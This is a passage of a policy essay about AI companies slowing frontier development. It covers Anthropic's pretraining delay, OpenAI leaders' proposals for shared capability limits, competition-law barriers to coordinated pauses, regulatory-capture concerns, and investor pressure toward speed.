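Anthropic has since gone further by itself. In his November essay, Amodei announced that it had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the delay was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted it. UA.News reported that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security, and is moving more than 100 other employees. Smaller research projects continue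 and will make up for part of the delay. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable.

The delay doesn't depend on rivals, so it avoids the weakness of the June pledge. But Anthropic decides when its safeguards are good enough, and outsiders can't check the dates because, as Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside the company had seen the original schedule. The blog gives one reason to believe the delay is real: Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus of 26 October, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

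If American companies are only a few months apart, a six-week delay uses up a large part of a lead. A company three months ahead would give up half of it. But Anthropic still sold new models despite the delay, releasing Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

OpenAI had made pauses of its own during the year, but other companies kept releasing models. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). This shows that a lone pause doesn't halt an industry within weeks, but not that Google ignored a chance to slow down, because companies prepare releases months ahead.

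Amodei thinks a company can still influence others by going first. He asks people who join Anthropic because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then take more interest in the practice. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that this can work but objects that Anthropic is also racing toward superintelligence, and that this makes others race too. Competition for staff can plausibly spread practices that cost little, such as using outside evaluators. It is less likely to spread a long delay, because a rival that refuses to delay may gain more in the market than it loses in recruitment.

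### Proposals for common limits

On 22 November Pachocki proposed that developers commit to common limits on capability, which would stay in place until researchers reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. The limits would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. According to *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (do Rosario, 2026), Altman endorsed the idea, but Pachocki didn't say where to set the first limit or when it should apply.

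This comes closer to a conditional pledge than anything the companies had signed, because it includes a trigger and a way to end the restraint. But the laboratories don't yet share a trigger. Pachocki acknowledged that they calculate perplexity differently, so their figures are hard to compare. An auditor could run the same test on every model, but a developer could still improve skills that the test doesn't capture.

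A few hours after Amodei's November essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed raising such limits in steps. A company would have to show that it could handle the risks of one level before moving to the next. According to UA.News, they didn't explain the government's role or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Amodei answers both questions by asking for a law that would require testing and let a regulator block dangerous models.

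A law would bind every American company, but Congress may not pass one. Democrats won both houses in the November midterm elections, which could bring more scrutiny of AI companies, but Trump opposes broad restrictions.

### Competition law

An agreement among rivals to delay their products can look like a cartel restricting supply, which competition law forbids because it harms customers. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes concern inside AI companies that working together would attract regulators' attention, and quotes Anthropic's request for guidance on what companies may do. An analysis in Lawfare argues that a coordinated pause may be the most valuable safety measure open to the industry, and also the kind of cooperation most likely to raise antitrust concerns.

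Whether an agreement has to be self-enforcing also depends on the law. Barrett notes that firms can sign contracts that courts will enforce if their cooperation is legal, but may not even be able to negotiate openly if it is illegal. Clear legal permission could therefore turn a conditional pledge into an assurance contract with enforceable penalties.

Regulators could give that permission through guidance or a narrow exemption. The exemption should cover tests, triggers and pauses, but not prices or customers. Competition authorities would still have good reason to watch, because companies could use meetings about a pause to fix prices. Companies wouldn't need an agreement with each other if a law required the pause, and a company that delays its own model for its own reasons doesn't need one either.

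### Does pacing protect the leaders?

Critics say that rules for slowing AI would mainly protect the companies already in front. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of "regulatory capture", or trying to shape the rules in its own favor. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video startup Argil, said of the November essay that rules only companies with large legal teams can handle would let those companies shut out competitors. He also objected that Amodei says a lot about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who would have the power to shut it down.

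The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that real capture happens slowly and mostly behind closed doors, while the debate about AI is public and voters are wary of the industry. Public debate and wary voters offer some protection against capture, but not complete protection. In October 2026, a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked. One of the company's lobbyists then promised to revise the text, including its provisions on federal rules overriding state laws. Amodei now says that states should remain free to set stricter standards and that compliance shouldn't shield companies from liability.

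Whether pacing helps the leaders depends on the rule. A waiting period that applies only to the most powerful new models slows the leaders and lets smaller companies catch up. Audits can favor the leaders, because smaller companies don't pay less for them. A $50 million audit takes 0.1% of revenue at a company that earns $50 billion a year, but 10% at one that earns $500 million. A complete pause also favors the leaders, because it freezes everyone's position.

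Lawmakers could reduce this effect by exempting models well below the frontier and paying for small companies' audits. The exemption should depend on a model's capabilities rather than its developer's size, because a small company at the frontier could be as dangerous as a large one.

### Money that rewards speed

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that investors have bet so much on speed that they won't let AI companies slow down. They cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic signed agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Many of these commitments run for years. Anthropic then raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November.

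A bill that a company must pay whether it races or paces doesn't by itself make racing more attractive. Suppose a company would earn 15 by racing and 12 by pacing. If it owes 10 for chips, racing leaves it 3 better off, the same as if it owed nothing. But if it owes 13, it can pay only by racing, and it may feel that it has no choice. Large commitments are therefore most dangerous when a company can meet them only if its next model arrives on time.

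While a training run is delayed, its chips can serve customers or run safety research. Companies could also write contracts that postpone payments if a law or a joint agreement halts training. Such clauses would be easier to negotiate before a pause than during one, when the supplier would already be losing money.

The evidence from investors is mixed. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were both heading for very large share offerings, but that OpenAI said it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the morning its delay made headlines. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is little evidence of what investors thought of the delay. Investors may also have judged six weeks too short to matter, and a year-long pause would be a much harder test of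 their support.
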